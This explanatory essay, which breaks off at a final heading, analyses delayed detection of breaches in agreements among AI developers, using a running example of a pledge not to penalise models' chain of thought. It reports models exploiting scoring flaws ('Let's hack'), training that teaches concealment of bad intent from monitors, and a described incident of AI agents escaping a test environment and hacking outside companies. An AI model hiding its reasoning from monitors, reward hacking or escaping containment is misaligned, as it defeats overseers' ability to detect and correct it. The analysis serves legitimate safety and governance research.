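# Delayed detection of breaches in agreements on AI training practices

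## Agreements on training practices and the points at which a breach can show

In an agreement on AI training practices, developers promise one another how they will train their models, rather than how the finished models will behave. The agreed practice makes training more expensive or the model less capable, so each developer follows it only if its rivals do. Training happens inside a company, on computers that outsiders cannot inspect, so a developer that quietly drops the practice may release its model and profit from it well before its rivals find out, if they ever do. Three views of this delay are possible. One is that patient rivals can tolerate it, another is that it removes the reason to comply, and the third is that developers should instead agree on rules whose breaches can be detected before a model is released.

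Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, build reasoning models, which write out their working, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The developers promise each other that nothing in their training will reward or penalise a model for what it writes there, and that they will score only the final answer or action. Partway through its next training run, Birch adds two penalties to the score without telling anyone. One is for long reasoning, because a model that writes less costs less to run. The other applies whenever a filter finds something in the reasoning that would embarrass the company. Birch's model ends up cheap and pleasant to read, while Alder, which kept the promise, sells a more expensive one.

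Birch has breached the agreement by failing to keep the agreed practice, which game theorists call defection. A breach can also be accidental, if a bug does what Birch did on purpose. The observation lag is the time from the start of the breach until rivals learn of it.

### Why leave the chain of thought alone

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the result, and training shifts the model toward whatever scored well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explains that when the grade depends only on the result, the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, is under little pressure except to help reach a good result. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned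 to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. Models that exploited a flaw in their scoring have often written this openly in their reasoning, in phrases like "Let's hack". A monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought, can flag such passages so that the developer can block the action or look closer. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from its reasoning what it is doing and why.

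Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that monitoring a model's written reasoning will work. The first is that models have to write out some of their reasoning on hard tasks. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models when the paper was written, a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the text at some point, because the text serves as the model's working memory. The second, weaker reason is that models tend to think aloud even on easier tasks, where they don't have to. Scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and conceals them, usually takes planning, so the first reason should apply to many of the worst cases.

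Suppose Birch's filter takes points off whenever the model writes about cheating on a task. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the score is the same either way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes such penalties as pressure on models to hide bad intentions while their underlying behaviour stays the same. Training without the penalty does not teach this kind of concealment, so the promise not to train on the chain of thought should make scheming easier to notice. It is less clear whether the promise also makes scheming less likely, because an honest record of a bad intention does not remove the intention, although a developer that sees an unwanted aim early has a chance to correct it.

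The rule's boundary is also unclear, because Alder's training puts some pressure on the chain of thought even if Alder complies to the letter. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same internal weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning as well. If human raters see the reasoning, it can affect their grades. Using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks may also, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. A workable agreement would have to specify which of these count as breaches.

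A flat ban on grading the reasoning directly might also forbid something useful, since such grading could make models reason in safer ways. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its present form might rule out better safety methods. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lends some support to that worry. Its experiments raised monitorability by training for it directly, both in models whose monitorability had degraded and in models where it had not. A developer that used this method would break a flat ban while serving its purpose. It is still unclear how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion.

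Developers' reasons for skipping the practice are mostly ordinary. Shorter reasoning saves money. Grading the steps as well as the result may help on tasks where the result alone is hard to judge. A company that shows the chain of thought to its users will feel legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe. Latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text, is also tempting because it could bring large gains in efficiency and capability. Davies and Bearman observe that most frontier developers appear to think monitorability is important, but that each may hesitate to make the sacrifices it requires without assurance that competitors will do the same.

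### The payoffs

That hesitation has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term in July 2026 for the wider question of slowing AI development, where a company that slows alone risks commercial defeat. The payoffs for Alder and Birch are the usual textbook numbers, with Alder's first in each cell.

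| | Birch complies | Birch skips the practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder skips the practice** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Alder complies, Birch gets 5 by skipping and 3 by complying. If Alder skips, Birch gets 1 by skipping and 0 by complying. Birch does better by skipping in either case, and the same holds for Alder, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. The numbers are not measurements of real companies, and for a single round only their order matters.

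Developers train one model after another, however, so they face the choice repeatedly, and Alder can respond to a breach by dropping the practice too. In a round when Birch cheats alone, it gains 2 points over honest cooperation (5 instead of 3), but in every later round when both skip the practice, it loses 2 (1 instead of 3). Because the gain comes once and the loss repeats, cheating looks like a bad choice, provided that Birch cares about the later rounds.

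A party's discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. At a discount factor of 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 today, and 3 points in the round after that are worth 2.43. At 0.2, 3 points in the next round are worth only 0.6, so the threat of losing them has little effect. Birch could have a low discount factor even if its managers are patient by temperament, because they may doubt that the company will survive or expect the present round to decide the race.

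The textbook game also assumes that both players learn at the end of each round what the other did, but developers such as Alder do not get this information. Each extra round that the breach stays hidden earns Birch another 5 and delays the punishment, which Birch discounts more the later it comes. Alder also cannot infer a breach from its own poor results, since its model may be selling badly because Birch cheated or because Birch has better engineers.

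### From training to outside study

A model usually passes from training to use inside the company, then to public release, and then into the hands of outside researchers. If nobody outside finds the breach earlier, the lag is a sum of three parts:

observation lag = training time left after the breach begins + time in internal use + time from release to discovery

**Training.** The best evidence of a breach exists at this stage, but outsiders have the least access to it. Birch's scoring code contains the two penalties, and the engineers who wrote them know why they are there. Alder sees neither penalty unless an employee talks, though outside evaluators might one day see them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with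 offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to it in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow. Evaluators with this access could find a penalty on the chain of thought during the training run. For Alder to benefit, they would need permission to read the scoring code and to tell a competitor what they had found.

**Internal use.** Staff often work with a model before the public can, and some outsiders have also had access at this stage. In a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, developers shared internal models, with their unedited chains of thought, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Davies and Bearman record Google DeepMind's statement that it may grant similar access where a specific safety question warrants it. A tester who opened Birch's model would find tidy, inoffensive reasoning, but a model with nothing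 to hide would produce the same thing. The harmful part can happen in the model's internal computation without showing in its written reasoning, so a tester needs to run experiments as well as read carefully.

Harm can also occur before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. A developer in Birch's position could run such a monitor and still miss a similar episode, because its training had taught the model to leave the revealing passages out of its chain of thought.

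**Release.** When developers release a new model, they publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran on it and is the first document that every rival can read. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". A rival can therefore learn of a symptom on the day a model ships, but the card may not reveal the cause. Press reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Reinforcement learning on a larger scale can also make a model's reasoning less readable as English, even when developers don't reward the reasoning itself, so monitorability can fall even when a developer has fully complied with an agreement.

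Birch also writes its own card. Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose against five indicators of monitorability. Each indicator appeared in at least one developer's reports, but no developer reported all five, and most of the figures came from private tests that outsiders could not repeat. A developer in breach could therefore leave out an unfavorable indicator without standing out. One of their recommendations is that developers report how faithfully the reasoning reflects the model's actual computation both before and after post-training, the later phase of training that includes reinforcement learning. A sharp drop between the two measurements would help narrow down the cause by showing which phase to examine.

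After release, outside researchers can test whatever parts of the model they can access, for as long as they like. If they can see the raw chain of thought, they can plant a hint that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also reword the reasoning and see whether the model does worse, which would suggest that the exact wording carried a hidden message. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides an easier method, a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade reasoning for legibility and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning appears in the text).

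But developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. It sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, and competitors could train their own models on it. The second reason is a particular problem here because the competitors are the other parties to the agreement. A bad test score would still be evidence about the model, and Alder would have to infer from it how the model was trained. To prove that Birch applied a penalty, Alder would probably need a document, a witness or a confession.

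Some breaches would be easier to spot. If the two had promised to keep their models' reasoning in text and Birch had then switched entirely to latent reasoning, there would be no readable chain of thought to show to permitted outsiders. Davies and Bearman treat that disappearance as the most immediate outside sign of such a change. Birch's actual breach leaves the text in place and alters only what the model tends to write.

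### What exists in December 2026

Three prominent initiatives of 2026 bear on restraint among AI developers. None of them is a verified agreement on a training practice.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry. The statement does not bind their employers. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that the developers should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

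On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls apply during both training and deployment, and their use in training is the accord's closest similarity to the case of Alder and Birch. The auditor would assess whether a company's own controls work. The reported terms contain no common rule about what a developer may reward.

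The commitments contain no penalty either. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism; the phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise, and the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the steps. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings could produce a rule on chains of thought.

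The most recent of the three is a proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The limits would apply to a model's capability, whatever training produced it, but they bear on the running case because the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer that had spoiled its models' chains of thought might fail that test, if someone competent ran it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman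 and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

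## The case that patient rivals can tolerate late detection

If Alder learns of Birch's penalties three years late, it can still drop the practice in response, and Birch will be worse off from then on. On this view, late detection weakens the threat that holds an agreement together but does not remove it. The theory of repeated games can be used to calculate how much of the threat remains. That can be enough to persuade a developer to comply if it cares enough about later years.

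### How long a lag the threat can survive

Suppose Alder follows a trigger strategy, a plan to cooperate until a stated sign of cheating appears and then withdraw cooperation for a set time or for good. Alder will keep the practice until it learns of a breach, then skip it in every later year. Birch has reason to believe this threat, because once Birch skips the practice, Alder earns more by skipping it too (1 instead of 0).

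Let c be Birch's yearly payoff when both comply (3 in the earlier table), t its payoff when it cheats alone (5), and p its payoff when both skip the practice (1). The discount factor is δ, and L is the number of years Birch cheats before Alder responds. In the textbook game, Alder responds in the next round, so L = 1.

If Birch complies for good, it earns c every year, which is worth this much today:

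c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ)

If Birch cheats, it earns t for the first L years and p in every year after that. The L years of cheating are worth t(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ). The years of punishment are worth δ^L × p / (1 − δ), because they begin L years from now. Birch has no reason to stop cheating early, since its first year of cheating has already set the punishment in motion. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

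c / (1 − δ) ≥ [t(1 − δ^L) + p × δ^L] / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ^L gives c ≥ t − δ^L(t − p), and rearranging that gives the lag condition:

δ^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

The right-hand side is Birch's gain from each year of unnoticed cheating (t − c, or 2) divided by the drop in its payoff when Alder responds (t − p, or 4), which gives 0.5. At a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the longest tolerable lag L satisfies 0.8^L = 0.5, so L is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1 years.

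The totals show the same thing. Complying for good is worth 3 / 0.2 = 15.

| Years before Alder responds | Value to Birch of cheating | Value to Birch of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 15 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 15 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 15 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 15 |

Each year of delay makes cheating more attractive, but it becomes worthwhile only when the delay reaches four years. With L = 1, the lag condition becomes the standard requirement for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played that game with an AI partner. The payoffs for t, c and p were 37, 30 and 17, so the players needed a discount factor of at least 7/20, or 0.35, to meet this requirement.

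The tolerable lag is sensitive to both the discount factor and the payoffs. With the original payoffs, it rises to 6.6 years at a discount factor of 0.9 and falls to 1.4 years at 0.6. If the discount factor stays at 0.8 but the payoff from cheating alone rises from 5 to 9, the limit falls to 1.3 years. Whether patient rivals can tolerate delay therefore depends on the particular numbers, and someone who accepts the reasoning can still conclude that a given agreement will fail.

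### Splitting one game into several

The calculation assumed that Alder always gets accurate news after the same delay. *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) presents a method that also works when the delay varies or the news is sometimes wrong. The method splits a single game with late news into several "threads", each of which is a game with prompt news.

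Suppose that news of each year's training always arrives in time for a decision three years later. Alder and Birch can then treat years 1, 4, 7 and so on as one game, years 2, 5, 8 and so on as a second, and years 3, 6, 9 and so on as a third. In year 4, Alder considers only what happened in year 1 and ignores years 2 and 3, which belong to the other games. By then it knows what Birch did in year 1, so there is no delay within each game. The only difference from the textbook game is that the rounds are three years apart, which makes the effective discount factor 0.8^3, or 0.512. Cooperation in the textbook game requires at least 0.5, so it survives here. If the rounds have to be four years apart, the effective discount factor falls to 0.41 and cooperation fails. The lag condition gave the same answers.

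The method's advantage is its generality. If sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome when news is immediate, they can also sustain it when news arrives within a fixed time limit, however noisy the news is. Delay only means they must be more patient. If a discount factor of 0.5 is enough without delay, the players need 0.79 when the rounds of a thread are three years apart and 0.93 when the gap is ten years.

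The method looks strange as advice to a company, because Alder might hear in year 2 about a breach from year 1 and have to keep complying until year 4. The wait helps the companies coordinate by giving Birch time to receive the same news, so that it can recognise Alder's response as punishment. If each side reacted as soon as it received news, one side's punishment could look to the other like a new breach.

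### When the news comes at random, or never

A secret breach may never come out, so the delay in detecting it has no fixed limit. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore study two models in which each player receives a signal of each round's play after a random lag, and some signals never arrive. A player doesn't know whether the others have received theirs. Each signal carries a timestamp, so the player who receives it can tell which round it concerns. They give the example of two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post, with the postmark as the timestamp. For Alder, the equivalent would be a leaked document that identifies the training run in which Birch applied its penalties.

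In both models, the players use delayed-response strategies, spacing the rounds of each thread so far apart that nearly every signal that will ever arrive has arrived before anyone responds to it. If 70% of signals arrive within one year, 90% within two and 97% within three, then with three-year spacing a player is missing the relevant signal only 3% of the time. This turns a game with frequent, long delays into a set of games in which delays are rare. The remaining task is to find strategies that still work when a signal is occasionally missing.

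In one of the models, the two players cannot communicate, and their signals are almost always correct when they arrive. To deal with signals that haven't arrived, Fudenberg and colleagues adapt a construction by Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski that divides each thread into blocks of rounds. At the start of a block, each player's plan is the best available whatever the other player has or hasn't seen so far. A signal about a block that is already over therefore gives neither player a reason to change plans.

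The result is a folk theorem. It applies to any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the lowest payoff its rivals can force on it. If the players are patient enough, they have strategies that yield those payoffs and that no player can gain by abandoning alone. Fudenberg and colleagues prove this for random lags of any length, provided that the chance of a signal never arriving is small enough.

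The lowest payoff that Alder or Birch can force on the other is 1, since each can always get at least that much by skipping the practice. Patient developers could therefore come as close as they liked to 3 each. They could also settle on an unequal arrangement. If Alder always complied and tolerated Birch skipping the practice one year in four, Alder would average 2.25 and Birch 3.5. Both figures are well above 1, so the theorem also covers arrangements very close to this one.

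The other model allows any number of players and noisier evidence, but the players have to communicate. Each round produces one signal, such as a test result, that reaches different players at different times. The players then exchange reports, which don't themselves reduce anyone's payoff. Each player reports either the signal it has seen for the round under review or that it has seen nothing. Players that have seen the signal can therefore inform the others, and all of them can respond together. If two reports conflict, or if every player reports nothing, they all stop cooperating in that thread for good. The penalty for conflicting reports deters players from lying about what a signal showed.

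A player that has seen nothing might invent a report to avoid the penalty for universal silence. Fudenberg and colleagues rule this out by assuming that when one player has heard nothing, somebody else probably has. The assumption fits poorly with a secret inside one company, because if Birch's engineers keep quiet, none of Birch's rivals will hear anything. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which a common cause breaks the assumption. Each player's lag has a part shared by everyone and a part of its own, and each part has the same small chance of lasting forever. A player that never hears anything should then think there is about a 50% chance that nobody else ever will, however small the original chance was.

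### A breach that may never come out

The simple lag condition can also take account of breaches that stay hidden. Suppose that Birch's breach has a probability q of never coming out and otherwise comes out after L years. Birch then faces punishment only with probability 1 − q, and the condition for compliance becomes

(1 − q) × δ^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, if detected breaches come to light after one year, cheating becomes worthwhile once the chance that a breach stays hidden for good exceeds 37%. That threshold falls to 22% for a two-year lag and 2% for a three-year lag. Even a perfectly patient Birch, with a discount factor of 1, would cheat if the chance of permanent secrecy were above 50%, so patience can make up for late detection but not for a high enough chance that detection never happens.

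Fudenberg and colleagues prove that missing signals do little damage as long as they are rare, but in their models each round's lag is independent of every other round's. A player that cheats year after year therefore takes a new risk each time. If each year's breach had a 40% chance of staying secret, the chance that ten years of cheating all stayed secret would be about one in ten thousand. Birch's penalties would sit in much the same scoring code every year, guarded by much the same people, so whatever hid them in the first year would probably hide them in the second. The formula with q seems closer to that situation, because it treats secrecy as something that either holds or breaks once, and it is less favourable to the agreement than the theorems are.

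### When some rivals find out sooner than others

With more than two developers, news of a breach may reach some rivals before others. A company that has just hired several of Birch's engineers might know of the breach long before Alder does. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) covers players who always learn the truth about one another, after fixed delays that differ from pair to pair. Kinateder assumes that players also learn their own payoffs late, so a sudden fall in earnings cannot reveal a breach.

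The folk theorem also holds in this setting. Everyone keeps to the original plan until the longest delay has passed and every player knows about the breach. Then the others punish the cheater together for long enough to cancel its gain, and a final phase compensates those who lost by punishing. If players are less patient, the delay can rule out some cooperative outcomes that prompt news would have allowed.

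A three-player example shows the size of that loss. Each player earns 3 when all comply. A lone cheater earns 4, a cheater earns 2 once one of the others has also stopped complying, and everyone earns 1 when nobody complies. If all news is immediate, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/3. In a second version, players 1 and 3 see each other's moves one round late, but all other news is still immediate. If player 1 cheats, it earns 4, then 2 in the round when only player 2 has reacted, and 1 from then on. The minimum discount factor rises to 0.414.

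The necessary discount factor never rises above 0.5 in this game, however long the other delays become, as long as every player has at least one rival that sees its moves at once. In the two-player game, it climbs toward 1 as the lag grows. The 0.5 limit depends heavily on the payoffs, because one rival's reaction is enough to cut the cheater's earnings from 4 to 2. In a market where one small competitor's response would barely affect Birch, that competitor's early knowledge would deter much less.

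### Noisy evidence

Theory suggests that delay can even help cooperation when the evidence is unreliable. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares the effects of more patience and faster reporting. If players see each other's actions perfectly, both make cooperation easier. If they see only imperfect signs, more patience still helps, but faster reporting makes cooperation harder when the players are already patient.

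Players who respond to noisy signs sometimes punish one another over false alarms, signs of cheating that appear even though everyone complied. If several rounds of news arrive together, the threat of a single punishment can discourage cheating in all of those rounds, so the players need fewer punishments. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, calculated this effect for a firm whose customers can judge its effort only by the quality of its product. Suppose the firm's payoff from perfect cooperation is 1, its extra gain from slacking is 0.5, and slacking doubles the chance of a bad product. By their formula, a very patient firm can then achieve a payoff of at most 0.5 if news of quality is immediate, 0.75 if it comes one period late, and 0.83 if it comes two periods late.

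Unpredictable delay is worse in the model than steady delay. If news is equally likely to arrive at once or two periods late, the best payoff is about 0.71, although the average delay is still one period. The firm in the model sells to a series of customers who each buy once, so the result does not transfer directly to a contest between rival developers.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014), delaying information lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from a baseline of about 56%. The experiment had 248 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they saw only a noisy sign of their partner's actions. Some saw the sign in real time, and others saw it in batches at the end of every 15 seconds. According to the standard theory, two players could together earn at most 20 points a period without the delay and more than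 29 with it. Letting the students tell each other how they planned to play raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points.

Much of the damage came in the first period. Once Evdokimov and Rahman accounted for what each pair chose then, the effect of the delay on the rest of the match was no longer statistically significant. Students who knew that news would come late may have trusted their partners less from the outset. A game that lasts minutes is very different from a contest between companies, and the delay had no significant effect in the practice matches. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect developers to use delay as cleverly as the theory allows, and some reason to think that talking helps. The signatories of the White House accord promised to hold regular meetings, which could give them a chance to talk.

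### What the theorems leave open

The folk theorems guarantee that some level of patience is high enough, but they don't give a figure for any real company. Obara and Bhaskar note that the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues concerns the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. The lag condition is more informative for a developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.8, and a four-year lag does not meet it.

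Reviewing the agreement more often also wouldn't make companies more patient in the relevant sense. If Alder and Birch met every month, a yearly discount factor of 0.8 would become a monthly one of about 0.98. But the four-year lag would then last 48 rounds, and the weight on the eventual punishment would still be 0.41. On a related question, Fudenberg and colleagues think it likely that their theorems would still hold if long lags became somewhat more common as players became more patient, but they do not know how fast that increase could be. They also do not know whether their two-player result extends to larger groups that cannot communicate.

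All of these results also depend on the game continuing. The discount factor can account for a steady risk that it will end. For example, a yearly factor of 0.8 could describe a perfectly patient Birch that sees a 20% chance each year that the contest will end. But the results may not hold if a single round could settle the contest for good, because the cheater might win before anyone could punish it.

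These models assume that players repeat the same game, but AI developers become more capable from one round to the next. In *Games with Delays*, Berwanger and van den Bogaard (2015) extended the method of separate threads to games whose circumstances change as the players act. By the time a signal arrives, the players may be in a different situation from the one it describes, and they may take a very long time to return to the old one. That makes it hard to guarantee anything to players who discount the future. Berwanger and van den Bogaard therefore prove their result for players who care about measures such as the long-run average, for whom no finite delay matters, which excludes a developer that needs revenue this year.

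*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Both lose everything if a disaster occurs. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when each company's new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, even though those capabilities earn nothing until then. A longer lag makes defecting more attractive because the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The lag condition leaves out this lead, since Birch's payoff drops to 1 as soon as Alder responds, however long Birch has been cheating. If part of the advantage outlasts the response, the 3.1-year limit is too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this problem using the response window, the time within which rivals must learn of a breach and act to deny the cheater its advantage.

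Even where every assumption holds, the theorems show only that cooperation is possible. Mutual cheating remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because neither developer gains by complying alone. *Playing Against the Machine* points out that the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. Even if Birch is patient enough to prefer lasting cooperation, it may skip the practice if it believes that Alder has already secretly done so. Late detection makes that belief harder to dispel, because Birch can be unable to distinguish several years of honest training by Alder from undiscovered cheating.

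## The case that late detection makes such agreements fail

The 3.1-year limit is based on the assumption that Alder's response takes away Birch's advantage. Pessimists about late detection reject that assumption for AI. A developer with a hidden lead might use its better models to build better ones still, or reach some capability that lets it shut out its rivals. By the time Alder learned of the breach, no change to its own training would hurt Birch much. Birch can work this out before it cheats, so the threat of Alder's response would not deter it.

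According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue is whether the winner of an AI race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Worry about this could lead even responsible developers to cut corners. An agreement could therefore fail because the parties believe a lead would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

### If the contest ends before the response

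The lag condition can take account of this worry, because a yearly chance that the contest ends works like extra impatience. If h is the chance each year that it ends for good, after which Alder can no longer affect Birch's payoff, Birch's effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h). The condition for compliance becomes

[δ(1 − h)]^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

The right-hand side is still 0.5 with the original payoffs. The table keeps δ at 0.8, which here covers only Birch's ordinary impatience.

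| Chance each year that the contest ends | Effective discount factor | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 0.72 | 2.1 years |
| 25% | 0.60 | 16 months |
| 50% | 0.40 | 9 months |
| 75% | 0.20 | 5 months |

At 50% a year, a breach must be detected within about nine months. Training and internal use could take up much of that time before outsiders see the model.

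This version's assumptions still favour the agreement, because cheating does not help Birch win. Suppose instead that the winner gets a prize of 20 points when the contest ends, and that each developer has an even chance of winning unless one has an advantage. If only Birch cheats, its chance rises to 60%. With a 50% chance that the contest ends in a given year, that advantage is worth an extra point a year (0.5 × 20 × 0.1). Birch's yearly gain from cheating rises from 2 to 3, and its loss when Alder responds rises from 4 to 5. The ratio of gain to loss is now 0.6, and the tolerable lag falls to under seven months.

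That calculation assumes the odds become even again once Alder responds. If Birch instead keeps its 60% chance, it loses only 4 points a year from Alder's response, the ratio rises to 0.75, and the tolerable lag is less than four months. If the lasting advantage is 70%, the ratio reaches 1 and no lag is tolerable. These figures exaggerate the problem for short lags because they give Birch its full advantage on the first day, whereas a real lead would take time to build. But they show that a lasting lead can do more damage to the agreement than impatience does.

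### A lead that outlasts the response

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that cheats keeps the lead it builds before it is detected. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a company that secretly works at full speed for a year gets ahead by six months of full-speed work. When its rival finds out, it punishes the cheater by moving to full speed too. Neither can go faster than that, so the gap never closes, and the faster pace makes the world riskier for both companies.

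Whether the companies' restraint survives late detection depends on how dangerous the race is. If the danger is low, they race however short the detection lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can hold only if the lag doesn't exceed some maximum. If the danger is high enough, restraint can hold at any lag, because each company would rather keep to the safe pace even if its rival never responded to a breach.

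In this model, the risk of a shared disaster makes cheating less attractive, whereas a chance of outright victory would make it more attractive. The same effect could support an agreement not to penalise the chain of thought if developers believed that the penalties might leave them with a dangerous AI system. Birch would then have a reason to comply even if Alder would never find out about a breach. But a company that adds such penalties to save money probably thinks the danger to itself is small.

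News that a rival is behaving well can also arrive late. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models two firms that each learn only after a random lag that the other has stopped racing. In one equilibrium, both firms race forever. Neither stops, so neither hears that the other has stopped, and a firm that has heard nothing does best to keep racing. Alder and Birch could get stuck in the same way if they start out distrustful.

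### The response window in Gan's model

Gan quantifies the response window and the cost of finding a breach within it. In the scenario, two governments agree to stop work on more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The leader begins six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, its catch-up time is the number of months it needs to match the paused leader. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

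Although the follower is six months behind, it needs 12 months to catch up. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion provides 81% of its initial progress, but closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research.

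Gan then assigns payoffs to the outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each government, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which they split evenly if neither breaks out alone. Active development subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Gan assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

| Outcome for a government | Calculation | Payoff |
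|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The numbers are illustrative, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma, with t = 3.2, c = 2.5 and p = 1.0.

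### How much monitoring is enough, and who will pay for it

If a government advances secretly, monitoring may reveal it within the response window. Its rival then restarts, and the cheater gets only 1.0. If the finding comes after the window has closed, the cheater keeps the full 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

chance of a timely finding ≥ (t − c) / (t − p) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%

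The ratio is the same as in the lag condition, but here it sets the minimum chance of a timely punishment, and late punishment doesn't count. With Alder and Birch's payoffs, that minimum would be 50%.

A 32% chance of failure is enough to deter a government that weighs the expected payoffs of cheating. It may still seem low for an agreement with such high stakes, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

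The cost of reaching 32% depends on the length of the window. Gan assumes that monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so the least monitoring that deters is

m = ln[(t − p) / (c − p)] / w = 0.383 / w

For a 12-month window, m is about 0.032 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months, far longer than the window. Deterrence works here because some findings come much sooner than average.

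Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each government 27m, and a government will join only if cooperation, after that cost, is worth at least as much as racing. Before the cost, cooperation is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 1.0, so the most monitoring either government will pay for is 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation is supportable if that much monitoring is enough to deter breaches, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

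The limit on what the governments would pay for is more restrictive for someone who wants real security. To hold a cheater's chance of success to 10% with a 12-month window, the governments would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

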